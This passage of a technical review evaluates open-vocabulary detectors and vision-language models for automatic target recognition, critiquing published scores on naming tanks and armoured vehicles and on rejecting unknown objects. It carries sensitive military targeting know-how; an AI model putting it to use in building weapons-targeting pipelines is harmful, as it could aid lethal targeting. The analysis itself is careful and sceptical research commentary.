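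Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between names is the main bottleneck, and the length of the list clearly matters. But Grounding DINO still missed 96% of the objects when it searched for one correct class at a time, so confusion between names cannot explain those misses. The difference in viewpoint is a more plausible cause, perhaps together with the strict filter.

The collapse with 80 names may also have a simpler cause, a limit on text length. Grounding DINO joins all the names into one text, and *Locate Anything on Earth* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model's text encoder accepts at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). If each name took three tokens plus a separator, 80 names would need 320 tokens, and the encoder might never process the end of the list. YOLO-World encodes each name separately, so it would not have this problem.

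The oracle modes also depend on information that no operator has, because they use the correct labels to choose which words to give the detector. The detector is never given the word "tank" for an image without a tank, so the results don't measure how often it would mistake something else, such as a shed, for one. The fifteenfold gain is therefore an upper estimate of what a shorter list would achieve in use. The results still support keeping the list short, and they give some indirect support to using the single keyword "vehicle".

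### Why changing the prompts did not help

Adding "Aerial view of" to the prompt raised Grounding DINO's precision from 60.4% to 92.6% but lowered its recall from 3.9% to 2.3%. Tsourveloudis suggests that the phrase is rare in training captions and makes the match too strict. Synonyms also lowered the score, possibly because they changed the meaning. For example, "boat" can include small pleasure craft when the label "ship" refers to commercial vessels.

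These explanations are plausible but untested. The prefix may instead have lowered all the confidence scores, so that fewer boxes passed the same threshold even if the detector ranked them as well as before. Average precision would help show whether the ranking got worse, but the study reports precision, recall and F1 at one setting. Either way, the prefix gave the detector no new information about what a car looks like from above.

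### Detectors trained on aerial images

The most direct response is to train the detector on aerial images. Pan and colleagues built a training set called LAE-1M, with about 1,600 categories. Part of it comes from existing collections labelled by people. For the rest, one model outlined objects in unlabelled images and a vision-language model named them. Because the detector can take only a limited length of text, the researchers gave it 60 category names at a time during training, including the categories present and a random sample of absent ones.

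The scores rose enormously. The table gives average precision out of 100, using an IoU of 0.5 for DIOR and a stricter measure for LAE-80C:

| Detector | Trained on LAE-1M | DIOR | LAE-80C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | No | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Grounding DINO | Yes | 83.6 | 17.7 |
| LAE-DINO (Pan and colleagues) | Yes | 85.5 | 20.2 |
| DisDop | Yes | 87.2 | 22.5 |

The last row comes from *DisDop*, in which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained part of their detector to imitate two larger models. RemoteCLIP matches overhead images with text, and DINOv3 is good at picking out local detail. They then trained the full detector on the labelled LAE-1M images. The detector by Yang and colleagues, also trained on LAE-1M, scored 23.1 on LAE-80C with text and 24.1 when it also received example images. These figures are not comparable with the 27.6% for OWLv2, which is an F1 score at a single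 threshold.

The adapted detectors are still open-vocabulary, but their results on DIOR and LAE-80C are not zero-shot. LAE-80C's images come from the validation portions of DIOR, DOTA, FAIR1M and xView, and LAE-1M includes labelled data from all four. Even if no test image appeared in training, the detectors had learned from labelled objects in the same collections, so Yang and colleagues describe DIOR and DOTA as "in-domain".

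Pan and colleagues also found that further training on a quarter of the DIOR training images left LAE-DINO's score almost unchanged at 85.6. The model had probably already learned most of what it could from those images.

Tests on other collections are more informative. Yang and colleagues found that LAE-DINO, using text alone, scored as follows at an IoU of 0.5:

| Test collection | Average precision |
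|---|---|
| LEVIR | 50.8 |
| HRRSD | 42.8 |
| AI-TOD | 31.5 |
| VisDrone (drone images of Chinese cities) | 2.3 |
| Military vehicles | 4.6 |
| Military aircraft | 3.7 |
| Naval ships | 4.7 |

Ten of HRRSD's 13 classes appear in LAE-1M, so the score mainly shows how well the detector finds familiar objects in a different image collection. The near-total failure on VisDrone shows that training on one kind of aerial image may not carry over to another. LAE-DINO beat the adapted Grounding DINO on both benchmarks in the previous table, but on the military vehicles it scored lower than Grounding DINO, which scored 10.4.

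A stricter test keeps the new classes out of the training images altogether. *ZoRI* (Huang, He and Wen, 2025) uses this test for a system that outlines objects in aerial images. Removing only the labels would leave the objects in the images, and the system could learn to treat them as background.

Huang and colleagues also explain that adaptation can make zero-shot recognition worse, because a model trained further on a limited set of classes tends to fit those classes too closely and lose some of what it learned from the web. To limit this, they freeze the image features that best distinguish between classes and retrain only the others. This preserves some general knowledge while the model adjusts to the view from above.

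Liezenga and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between viewpoints. Further training on VisDrone improved their detectors' performance on the military footage shot from the air but reduced it on the footage shot from the ground. An operator who uses both drones and ground vehicles might therefore need two versions of the detector, or training data that covers both views.

### Detectors that need no word list

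Some detectors do not need the user to supply a list of words, an approach that *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) calls prompt-free detection. The paper describes one such detector, GRiT, which proposes regions and then uses a language model to write a description of each one. YOLOE can also run without a prompt. According to *YOLOE-26* (2026), which combines YOLOE with a newer YOLO model, the detector can match objects against a built-in vocabulary instead.

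The prompt-free version of YOLOE could help find objects that the operator did not think to ask for. Low scores would remain a problem, because the detector must still decide which regions contain an object, and it learned to do so from the objects in its training data. YOLOE's 2.0% recall on LAE-80C came from a test with class names, so it does not show how well the prompt-free version would work on aerial images.

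Fixed-list detectors can also work without a prompt, since a user can merge all of a detector's vehicle labels into one. One such detector, RT-DETR, performed best in the test by Liezenga and colleagues. It was better at finding people and vehicles than YOLO-World, even though the latter can accept any word. When a second model names the objects, a detector's ability to handle new words may matter less than how well it finds small or partly hidden objects.

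## How a vision-language model names each object

The pipeline crops the image to each box and sends the crop to a vision-language model, which returns a name. The model first converts the crop into a series of embeddings, one for each small patch of the image. A language model then takes these embeddings and a written instruction, called a prompt, and generates an answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the image, the prompt and the text generated so far. CLIP, by contrast, can only score words supplied in advance.

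Cropping and enlarging the image makes a small vehicle fill the model's input image, but it cannot restore details of the wheels or turret that the camera never recorded. With the same lens, a vehicle 100 pixels long at 1,000 m is 20 pixels long at 5,000 m and covers a twenty-fifth as many pixels.

### Three ways to ask for a name

Ranasinghe and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt:

- *Free naming.* The prompt is "Name the specific vehicle with a single response."
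- *List naming.* The list of labels in the prompt includes the word "novel", for an object that fits none of the others.
- *Step-by-step naming.* The model describes the vehicle's attributes, such as its shape and colour, reasons from them to a type, and then gives a one-word label. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting.

Step-by-step naming works with or without a list, so there were four conditions in all.

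The free-naming prompt is worded as if every crop shows a vehicle. Some of the detector's low-confidence boxes may contain a boulder or a patch of sand instead, but asking for "the specific vehicle" encourages the model to name a vehicle anyway. The list prompt uses the word "object" and lets the model answer "novel" instead of choosing a listed name. The published results don't show how often the models chose "novel", or whether they chose it for the right objects.

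Describing the vehicle first can help because the model then uses the description when it chooses the label. If it has just written "eight wheels, no turret", it is less likely to write "tank" next. In one thermal image, free naming labelled an armoured personnel carrier a "tank", while step-by-step naming gave the correct type. Mistakes in the description can also lead to mistakes in the label. If the description wrongly mentions a turret, the model will probably choose a label that matches.

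### The models and the images

The study covered 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Three were large commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), nine were smaller open models, and CLIP served as a baseline. The images came from three collections:

- *ADAS* contains road scenes for driver-assistance research. It has 26,442 labelled frames and 15 categories, including cars, lorries and pedestrians, and combines colour and thermal images.
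- *DSIAC* contains 2,595 images of eight classes of military vehicle, at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 m.
- *AIS* is the set of 200 synthetic desert images described earlier. The researchers also made a version with simulated rain.

DSIAC is the most relevant dataset for ATR because distance is a basic problem in surveillance. The road scenes contain mostly familiar objects, so they are more useful for testing how a model handles thermal images than how it handles new classes.

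The paper does not make clear whether the accuracy figures count objects that the detector missed.

### Accuracy at different distances

The table shows the accuracy of six of the models on DSIAC, using step-by-step naming with a list:

| Model | 1,000 m | 2,000 m | 3,000–5,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.61% | 73.45% | 36.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.71% | 70.37% | 32.78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.52% | 66.14% | 30.70% |
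| CogVLM | 68.05% | 57.95% | 20.68% |
| LLaVA-Next | 53.78% | 48.82% | 17.19% |
| CLIP | 18.40% | 14.21% | 1.43% |

Guessing among eight names would score 12.5%, or about 11% if "novel" counts as a ninth option. At the longest distances, GPT-4o therefore did about three times as well as guessing, but it still misnamed nearly two in three vehicles.

GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed between 1,000 and 2,000 m, then halved in the last column, which combines 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 m. The table doesn't show where the drop occurred, so an operator can't use it to find the maximum useful range. If each distance had the same number of images and accuracy was still 60% at 3,000 m, for example, it would average only about 25% at 4,000 and 5,000 m.

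CLIP's 1.43% accuracy is far below what guessing would give, which suggests that its errors weren't random. It may often have matched poor crops to "novel". If every vehicle's type was on the list, that answer would always count as wrong, even though declining to name a blurred crop may be the best available answer. The published figures don't separate "novel" answers from wrong names.

The list and the step-by-step prompt did not help every model. On the desert images, GPT-4o scored 64.20% with free naming, 64.27% with the list, 64.42% with the step-by-step prompt, and 69.03% with both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more, rising from 63.84% with free naming to 73.29% with both.

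Four of the smaller models did worse on DSIAC at both 1,000 and 2,000 m when the researchers added steps to the list. Phi-3.5-Vision dropped the most, from 53.65% to 41.76% at 2,000 m. In these results, step-by-step prompting helped mainly the larger models, although Ranasinghe and colleagues describe it as an improvement in general. Smaller models may generate less accurate descriptions, which then lead to wrong labels. This matters for drones and vehicles that have to run a small model on board.

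### Rain, thermal images and a tank called a boat

Simulated rain lowered most scores slightly. With free naming, GPT-4o fell from 64.20% to 61.24%. With steps and a list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 73.29% to 66.14%, but GPT-4o rose from 69.03% to 70.92%. Rain is unlikely to make a vehicle easier to recognise, so that rise of about two points probably shows roughly how much the scores vary by chance.

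In one rainy image, GPT-4o labelled a tank "boat". Its explanation cited "the curved hull and the surrounding water" and described the dark silhouette against lighter water as typical of a boat. The collection depicts a desert, so the "water" was probably an effect of the simulated rain. A smaller model, LLaVA-Next, did not identify the same object as any vehicle.

Both answers count as errors in an accuracy score, but they would affect an operator differently. A missing label might lead someone to look again. The answer "boat" comes with specific reasons that sound based on a careful look at the image, and an operator who reads only the text can't tell that the water isn't there. Checking the explanation against the image could catch the mistake, although in a badly degraded image the operator may not be able to see the vehicle either.

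The evidence on thermal images is thin. Ranasinghe and colleagues report that the large models greatly outperformed YOLO-World's own labels on colour and greyscale images, and that the improvement was smaller on thermal images. They give no scores for YOLO-World and no separate accuracy for thermal images, so readers cannot check the size of either improvement.

The overall scores for the road scenes are surprisingly low. GPT-4o reached 63.06% with steps and a list, about ten points below its score for military vehicles 1,000 m away. Road vehicles should be easier to name because they are far more common in training data. Thermal images and small or partly hidden vehicles may have lowered the average, but the results don't separate these causes.

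### Problems with the scores

When the model names objects freely, its words may not match the official labels, so the researchers needed a way to decide which answers were correct. For each true class, they accepted the word the model used most often as the name of that class.

This is reasonable when the model uses a synonym, such as "lorry" for "truck", but it also rewards consistent mistakes. Suppose a model is shown ten armoured carriers and labels six of them "tank", three "carrier" and one "truck". Because "tank" is the most common label, this method would accept it as the name for a carrier and give the model 60%, although only three answers were right. If the model also labels real tanks "tank", an operator could not use its labels to tell the two types apart, yet both could receive high scores. The paper does not mention a rule to stop two classes from sharing a word.

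The method also requires someone to group the images by their true class labels before counting the words, and a system in the field has no such labels. The list-naming scores don't depend on this grouping, so they are a better guide to what an operator would see.

The CLIP scores are also hard to interpret because CLIP doesn't generate text. It can't name an object freely or describe one step by step, but the tables contain scores for it in all four conditions, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained them.

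The desert collection is also small. If each of the 200 images counts once, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 64% extends about 7 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 200) ≈ 0.067

The true accuracy on similar images could plausibly be from 57% to 71%, so the 0.36-point difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in free naming is no reason to prefer one over the other. However, the score can't be a simple count of correct images, because 64.20% of 200 is 128.4. The researchers may have scored several vehicles per image or averaged across classes. Scoring more vehicles would narrow the interval, but by less than if each vehicle were in a separate scene, because vehicles in the same scene share background and lighting.

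The free-naming scores also contain an unusual pattern. The table shows it for five models:

| Model | Road scenes | Clear desert | Clear desert minus road | Rainy desert | Clear minus rainy desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.23 | 64.20 | 5.97 | 61.24 | 2.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.61 | 60.62 | 6.01 | 57.63 | 2.99 |
| LLaVA-Next | 43.30 | 49.30 | 6.00 | 46.30 | 3.00 |
| InstructBLIP | 17.13 | 23.13 | 6.00 | 20.12 | 3.01 |
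| CLIP | 5.43 | 11.48 | 6.05 | 8.45 | 3.03 |

Across all 13 models, scores differ by 5.97 to 6.05 points between the clear desert and the road scenes, and by 2.96 to 3.03 points between clear and rainy desert. The pattern is similar on DSIAC, where the free-naming score at 1,000 m is 8.97 to 9.02 points above the road score for nine of the 13 models.

Independent measurements would be unlikely to agree this closely, because the models range from very weak to fairly good and the road and desert tests use different images. If each desert image counted once, one more correct answer would change a score by 0.5 points, yet the effect of rain varies by only 0.07 points across the 13 models. With list naming, the same two differences range from 4.16 to 8.06 points and from 0.75 to 5.47 points, which is closer to the expected spread.

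The paper doesn't explain the pattern. Until someone does, the free-naming scores are weak evidence of how much rain or desert terrain affects recognition. They also aren't three separate confirmations of which model is best, because the ranking on the road scenes almost determines the other two. The list-naming scores don't show the pattern, but other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on them for a particular model or range.

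### Looking up a description

A vision-language model normally can't name a vehicle that appeared after the model's training data was collected. A list of names can supply the name, but not what the vehicle looks like. Retrieval supplies both by searching a database of descriptions before the model answers.

Chang and Chen tested their retrieval system on ten car models launched after 2023. Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images, described the front of each car from one photograph, and the system stored these descriptions. Gemma 3 then described each test photograph in the same way. The system used CLIP's text encoder to find the five closest stored descriptions, and Gemma 3 chose one of those five cars.

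The test used ten photographs of each car. CLIP alone identified 21% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, and the retrieval system identified 37%. Retrieving only one description gave the best result, 39%, so the reported improvement of "nearly 20%" is a gain of 18 percentage points.

The system scored best when it retrieved only the closest stored description, which left Gemma 3 nothing to choose between in the last step. The difference of two photographs is too small to show that having Gemma 3 compare descriptions did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

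Chang and Chen also did not test Gemma 3 with the ten names but without the database, so some of the gain may have come from using a newer and larger model than CLIP. They chose recent cars to make sure that CLIP had not seen them in training, but Gemma 3 is a 2025 model and may have seen some of them.

They also present the method as a way to recognise a new car from text without needing images, but each stored description came from a photograph. Using descriptions from a specification sheet or a witness would be a harder test, and more relevant to a military vehicle that nobody has photographed clearly.

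Descriptions can fail when they omit the details that set an object apart. The system recognised all ten photographs of the Rolls-Royce Spectre, but its precision for that car was only 0.29, so it must have answered "Spectre" for about a third of all 100 photographs. It never recognised the Mazda EZ6. The two cars don't look much alike, but Gemma 3 described both as having narrow horizontal headlights, a simple grille and a smooth bonnet. It left out details of the trim and the grille's texture that would have distinguished them.

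Descriptions of military vehicles can be too general to tell similar models apart. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* uses the same description, "a wheeled amphibious armored personnel carrier", for the BTR-60 and BTR-70 in its radar image captions. The T-62 and T-72 also share a description. With only these captions in its database, a system could narrow the target to two vehicles but could not determine which one it was.

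Retrieving images instead of text avoids having to describe every visible difference. *SAR-RAG* (2026) describes a system that finds the five stored radar targets whose embeddings are closest to the new image and gives them to a language model. Retrieval raised the model's accuracy slightly, to nearly perfect, and reduced some rare but large errors. The researchers had already trained the model on target-recognition data, so this was not a zero-shot test. An operator can add a new entry without retraining the model, and can limit the search to images taken from a similar sensor angle. But the approach needs at least one image of the new target, and there may not be one.

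### Tests of newer models

The models that Ranasinghe and colleagues tested are now old, and current ones may do much better, but there seems to be no published test of 2026 models naming military vehicles photographed from the ground. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) includes GPT-5.4, but its test images include birds and other species. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) is more relevant because it includes 196 car models and 102 aircraft variants. The car and aircraft image collections date from 2013, though, so a model may have trained on them.

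The closest military test, *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026), uses 10,738 satellite and other overhead images of places such as airports, ports, radar facilities and launch sites. Its questions cover 20 tasks, including naming the type of site, counting objects and estimating distances, and most have four possible answers.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score, at 71.4%. GPT-4o scored 69.6%, ahead of the much newer GPT-5.4 (64.0%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (62.6%). The differences were larger when the models had to choose a specific type of site, such as one kind of radar. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.9% on this task, GPT-4o 77.2% and GPT-5.4 only 41.2%. A newer model may therefore do worse on military images, so an operator who replaces one model with another would need to test the system again.

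The exact averages need some caution because, for all five commercial models, the score for estimating areas is identical to the overall average to two decimal places. GPT-5.4 also drafted the questions, which people then checked, so it may have had an advantage, though it did not score highly.

The multiple-choice questions may also be easier than real identification. Lai and colleagues used CLIP to rank the possible wrong answers by their similarity to the image, then discarded the most and least similar. This removes obviously wrong options, but also those most easily confused with the correct answer. For example, a question about an image of a T-72 could leave out the T-62, even though an analyst might need to tell the two apart.

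### Comparison with people

*Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) tests vehicle matching and provides a human baseline. Mots'oehli and Babeli drove a car with front and rear cameras on South African roads, then selected 500 cases in which a vehicle appeared in front of the car and later behind it. Given a picture of the vehicle from the front camera, a model had to find the same vehicle among at least three candidates in a picture from the rear camera.

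This task tests whether the model can pick out the details that distinguish one vehicle from another, which it also needs for naming. The task requires no knowledge of names, and memorized web captions help little because the correct answer depends on the particular vehicle.

The researchers tested seven vision-language models in June and July 2026 and recruited 25 adults, who each judged 40 cases. They showed the front vehicle as part of the full scene, as a crop, or (for the models only) as a black silhouette. SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, compared the embeddings of the crops without using any words. The table shows the percentage of correct matches:

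| | Full scene | Crop | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0 | 92.2 | – |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 62.8 | 76.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 58.4 | 74.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning | 58.8 | 71.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning | 44.6 | 58.4 | 28.6 |
| SigLIP2 | – | 74.0 | – |
| Random choice | – | 17.8 | – |

On crops, the best model scored about 16 points below people with no special training. The gap was largest for small vehicles. In the third of cases where the rear vehicle was smallest, people still got 93.2% right, while Llama 4 Scout fell to 38.7% on crops. The models apparently missed details that people could still use, so the number of pixels is not the only limit on recognising distant vehicles.

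GPT-5.5 scored only 2.6 points higher than SigLIP2, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 7.4, so the advantage could be due to chance. But the two models often failed on different cases. On crops, GPT-5.5 alone was right in 81 cases and SigLIP2 alone in 68. A system that always chose the correct answer when either model gave it would get 451 of the 500 cases right, or 90.2%, close to the human score. No such system exists, but the result suggests that comparing embeddings and asking a language model provide partly different information.

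Without reasoning, nearly all the models scored between 6.6 and 16.4 points higher on crops than on full scenes, while people did slightly better with the full scene. This supports sending crops to the naming model, but cropping also makes the vehicle appear larger, so the improvement may come from the vehicle's size as well as from removing the background.

Reasoning, like step-by-step prompting, affected some models more than others. On crops, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 12.6 points (95% interval 8.4 to 16.8), but GPT-5.5's by only 1.8 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.8).

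These results cover about two hours of driving, almost all in daylight, and do not include military vehicles. People might do worse if they had to know the names of 20 kinds of armoured vehicle, and a large model might have the advantage there.

The smallest model in the test, LLaVA-OneVision, chose the first candidate every time and scored 27.4% because the first candidate was correct that often. Its answers were all in the correct format, so the format gave no sign of the problem. People tended to take longer when they were wrong, with a median on crops of 7.0 seconds for correct answers and 20.5 seconds for incorrect ones.

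## How a system recognises what it does not know

When a model matches images with words, its confidence scores show only which listed word fits best, so the user gets no warning when none of them fits well.

### Why some listed class always wins

CLIP computes a cosine similarity, sᵢ, between the crop and each word on the list. A function called softmax then turns these similarities into confidence scores that sum to one. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, write it as:

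P(i) = exp(τ sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ sⱼ)

The sum runs over every word on the list, and the factor τ sets how much small differences count. Let τ be 100, a typical value for CLIP, and suppose a crop of a tank has a similarity of 0.26 with "tank", 0.24 with "lorry" and 0.20 with "boat". If the user also lists "self-propelled gun", its similarity is 0.27. The crop stays the same throughout this table, and only the list changes:

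| Words on the list | Tank | Lorry | Boat | Self-propelled gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, lorry, boat | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | – |
| Tank, boat | 99.8% | – | 0.2% | – |
| All four | 26% | 4% | 0.1% | 70% |

Removing "lorry" makes the system look almost certain, and adding "self-propelled gun" makes it look confident of the wrong answer.

Now suppose the crop shows a shed, with similarities of 0.16, 0.13 and 0.12 to the first three words. All three matches are poor, but "tank" gets a confidence of 94%, higher than it got for the real tank. Softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities, and "tank" has a larger lead here.

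Many detectors instead use a sigmoid function, which converts each word's score separately, so the scores need not sum to one and can all be low. The list of words still affects the scores, however. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) report in *NegAS* that YOLO-World multiplies the image features at each point by a weight that depends on the closest listed word, which suppresses regions that resemble none of the words. This may explain why Ranasinghe and colleagues saw scores change with the keywords, and why novel objects scored so low.

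### What "unknown" means when the list can change

For a conventional classifier, an unknown object is one whose class was missing from the training labels. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that for a vision-language model, an unknown object is one whose class is missing from the list of words the user supplies. If the user types only "lorry" and "boat", a tank is unknown, even if the model was trained on thousands of pictures of tanks.

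This definition makes testing simple. Miller and colleagues ran each image twice, first with all the class names and then with the correct names removed. Every answer in the second run was wrong, and the system should have rejected it. They tested six classifiers on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes.

A system can reject answers below some confidence threshold. When researchers set the threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, at best 58% of the accepted answers were correct. For CLIP the figure was 46%, compared with 38% with no threshold, so the filter helped very little.

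The test is demanding because removing the correct name still leaves 999 others on the list, some of them for similar things, such as ImageNet's many breeds of dog. This is more like telling a T-62 from a T-72 than telling a tank from a shed. The precision figures also depend on the test's mix of one unlisted case for every listed one, which few surveillance sites would match.

Seven open-vocabulary detectors did no better on COCO, producing between about 23 and 300 wrong boxes per image when the correct names were removed from the list. The researchers set no minimum score, so most of those boxes may have had low scores, but the scores did not separate them well from correct boxes. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct boxes, no more than 22% of the accepted boxes were correct. ViLD had the highest average precision of the seven when the correct names were on the list, but the worst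 overall result at rejecting errors.

When Miller and colleagues added related classes to the list, the classifiers got worse both at naming listed objects and at rejecting unlisted ones. This suggests that listing every noun in the dictionary, so that nothing is missing, would not solve the problem.

### A threshold on the top score

The simplest rule accepts the best name only if its score reaches a threshold θ:

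accept if maxᵢ P(i) ≥ θ

This fails with the shed, because any threshold that accepts the real tank at 88% also accepts the shed at 94%. A threshold of 0.20 on the raw similarity would accept the tank (0.26) and reject the shed (0.16). But in the tests by Miller and colleagues, raw similarity separated correct answers from errors less well than softmax for all five classifiers on which they compared the two. This may be because some words match almost every image fairly well, so a similarity of 0.20 is stronger evidence for some words than for others.

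A detector's confidence threshold can also reject objects because they are small. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, measured the scores of three detectors on eight everyday categories. Grounding DINO's average score was 0.52 for large objects and 0.18 for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Detecting half of the objects in each size group required a threshold of 0.476 for large objects and 0.129 for small ones.

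Their explanation is that the detector averages image features over the object's area, and averaging over fewer pixels leaves more noise. They approximate the expected score as:

score ≈ c × (1 − κ / 2a)

Here c is the score without noise, a is the area in pixels and κ is the amount of noise. If c is 0.40 and κ is 200, an object of 100 by 100 pixels scores about 0.40, and the same object at 20 by 20 pixels scores 0.30. Part of the drop is justified, because the detector was also less accurate on small objects, with an average precision of 0.43 compared with 0.70 for large ones.

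General words in the prompt lower the score too. For large objects, Grounding DINO's average score was 0.41 when the prompt was the specific name, such as "a dog", and 0.19 when it was "an object". For small objects with the general prompt, the average was 0.07. A pipeline that searches for distant targets with the single word "vehicle" may therefore give them low scores both because they look small and because the prompt is general. In a further test, size affected the score more for the rarer classes of LVIS than for common classes, so small size may lower the scores of unusual military vehicles more than those of common objects.

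Before vision-language models, ATR researchers trained classifiers specifically to reject unknown objects. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, used the DSIAC images of eight vehicle types, treating five as known and three as unknown. An ordinary classifier first picks the nearest known type. A second classifier, trained only to separate that type from the others, then scores the vehicle, and the system rejects it as unknown if the score is below 0.9.

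They reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known vehicle scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | 1,000 m, visible | 3,000 m, visible | 3,000 m, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | 96.1 | 89.7 | 86.1 |
| Safaei and colleagues | 98.6 | 92.0 | 87.5 |

The gains at 3,000 m are smaller than the variation between runs, which was 7 to 9 points for the new method. At that distance, in visible light, an older method called OpenMax was slightly more accurate at the combined task of naming the known vehicles and rejecting the others (81.8% against 81.2%). Safaei and colleagues believed theirs was the first work on open-set classification for ATR, but *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) lists papers from 2016 and 2017 on radar targets.

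These scores look much better than those of the vision-language models, but the task was easier. The classifier had two advantages that a zero-shot system lacks: labelled images of all five known types, and vehicles that the researchers had already cropped with the correct box.

### Adding "none of these" classes

Another remedy is to add words for things that the user does not want. If the shed has a similarity of 0.20 with "building", adding that word gives the shed somewhere else to go. A method called NegLabel adds 10,000 such negative words and computes the share of confidence that stays with the listed classes. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, give the formula:

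S = Σ_listed exp(τ sᵢ) / (Σ_listed exp(τ sᵢ) + Σ_negative exp(τ sⱼ))

With "building" as the only negative word, S falls to 0.02 for the shed, so the system rejects it. If "building" has a similarity of 0.15 with the tank, S for the tank stays very close to 1.

Negative words can also cause the system to reject real targets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) identifies two causes. A single negative word may match the target too well, as "self-propelled gun" would match the tank, or thousands of weak matches may add up. If each of 10,000 negative words has a similarity of only 0.17 with the tank, their combined weight slightly exceeds that of the listed words, and S drops from almost 1 to 0.48.

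Miller and colleagues measured this trade-off using random strings such as "braxl" as negative words. With 2,500 of them, the classifier ImageBind made 22,872 errors on unlisted objects, down from 50,000, but its accuracy on listed objects fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. Adding 100 random embeddings to a detector called Detic removed all 495,200 of its errors, but reduced the number of correct boxes from 14,670 to 371.

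Carefully chosen words work better than random ones. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model for things that look like the listed classes but mean something different, and kept 20 of them. They then trained YOLO-World with these words, changing only a few numbers that stand in for the phrase "a photo of" before each class name (a technique called prompt tuning). Their rejection score subtracts the best negative match from the best listed match:

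score = max_listed s − max_negative s

The method uses only the best match on each side, so thousands of weak matches cannot add up. However, one close match can still cause a false rejection.

Researchers often compare methods by choosing the threshold that accepts 95% of the listed objects, then reporting the share of unlisted objects that it also accepts (FPR95). In a test with 20 listed classes and unlisted objects from the OpenImages collection, prompt tuning without negative words gave an FPR95 of 47.0%. Adding the single word "object" as a negative lowered it only slightly, to 45.3%, while the 20 chosen words lowered it to 23.3%.

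That last figure may be optimistic. The rate was 40.6% with 10 negative words and 38.2% with 30, so the improvement depends heavily on using exactly 20. If the researchers chose that number because it gave the best result on the test images, the method would probably do worse on new ones.

The selection rule is also a concern for ATR because it discards candidate negative words that are too close in meaning to a listed class, such as "school bus" when the list includes "bus". For a user looking for a T-72, it might discard "T-62", which could be the most useful negative word.

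### Distance in embedding space

A system can also ignore words and compare the crop's embedding with stored images of known objects. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(z) = minₖ √((z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ))

Here z is the embedding of the crop, μₖ is the average embedding of class k, and Σ describes how widely embeddings normally vary in each direction. The system rejects the crop if d exceeds a threshold. Suppose the embeddings of tank images usually vary by 0.1 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A crop that lies 0.3 from the average in the first direction has a distance of 3, which is unusual for a tank. The same 0.3 in the second direction gives a distance of only 0.6.

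The measure needs example images, and a zero-shot system may have none. It can use the embedding of the class name in place of μₖ, but the embedding of "tank" is a poor estimate of the centre of the tank images. Hu and colleagues show that text and image embeddings occupy different parts of the space, which they call the modality gap, and prove that better wording alone cannot remove it.

In one comparison on ImageNet, a training-free Mahalanobis method was almost useless because it accepted 98.9% of unlisted objects at the usual threshold. A nearest-neighbour method needed training images but still accepted 42.2%, about the same as a threshold on the top softmax score (43.9%).

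Hu and colleagues' own method starts from the text embeddings and adjusts them as images arrive. If the NegLabel score S is at least 0.95, the system treats the image as a listed object and moves the listed classes towards it. If S is 0.05 or less, it adjusts the negative classes instead. The table shows FPR95 on a second benchmark, which separates unlisted objects that resemble the listed classes from those that do not:

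| Method | Similar objects | Dissimilar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | 79.0% | 68.5% |
| NegLabel, with 10,000 negative words | 69.5% | 23.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | 52.9% | 13.2% |

Recent methods are much better at rejecting objects that look nothing like the target. But the best one here still accepts more than half of the objects that resemble the target, which would include a new variant of a familiar armoured vehicle.

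Learning from incoming images can also reinforce mistakes. If a new kind of carrier scores 0.96 as a listed object, with "tank" as the best match, the system will shift its representation of "tank" towards the carrier and may accept the next such carrier more easily. The system in use also gradually diverges from the tested version.

### Asking the model itself

A vision-language model that answers in words can simply receive the question "Is this vehicle one of the types on the list?" The developer can then compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

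confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.15, the confidence is 0.80. This score is again normalised, now over only two words, so it can be high even when the model has little basis for either answer.

The result may also depend on how the question is worded. "Is this vehicle missing from the list?" should give a confidence of 0.20, but many models handle negation badly. Asking the model for reasons is not a reliable check, because it can explain a wrong answer in detail, as in the example of the tank called a boat. The "novel" option in list naming is another version of this approach and needs the same check on objects that are missing from the list.

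### Calibration

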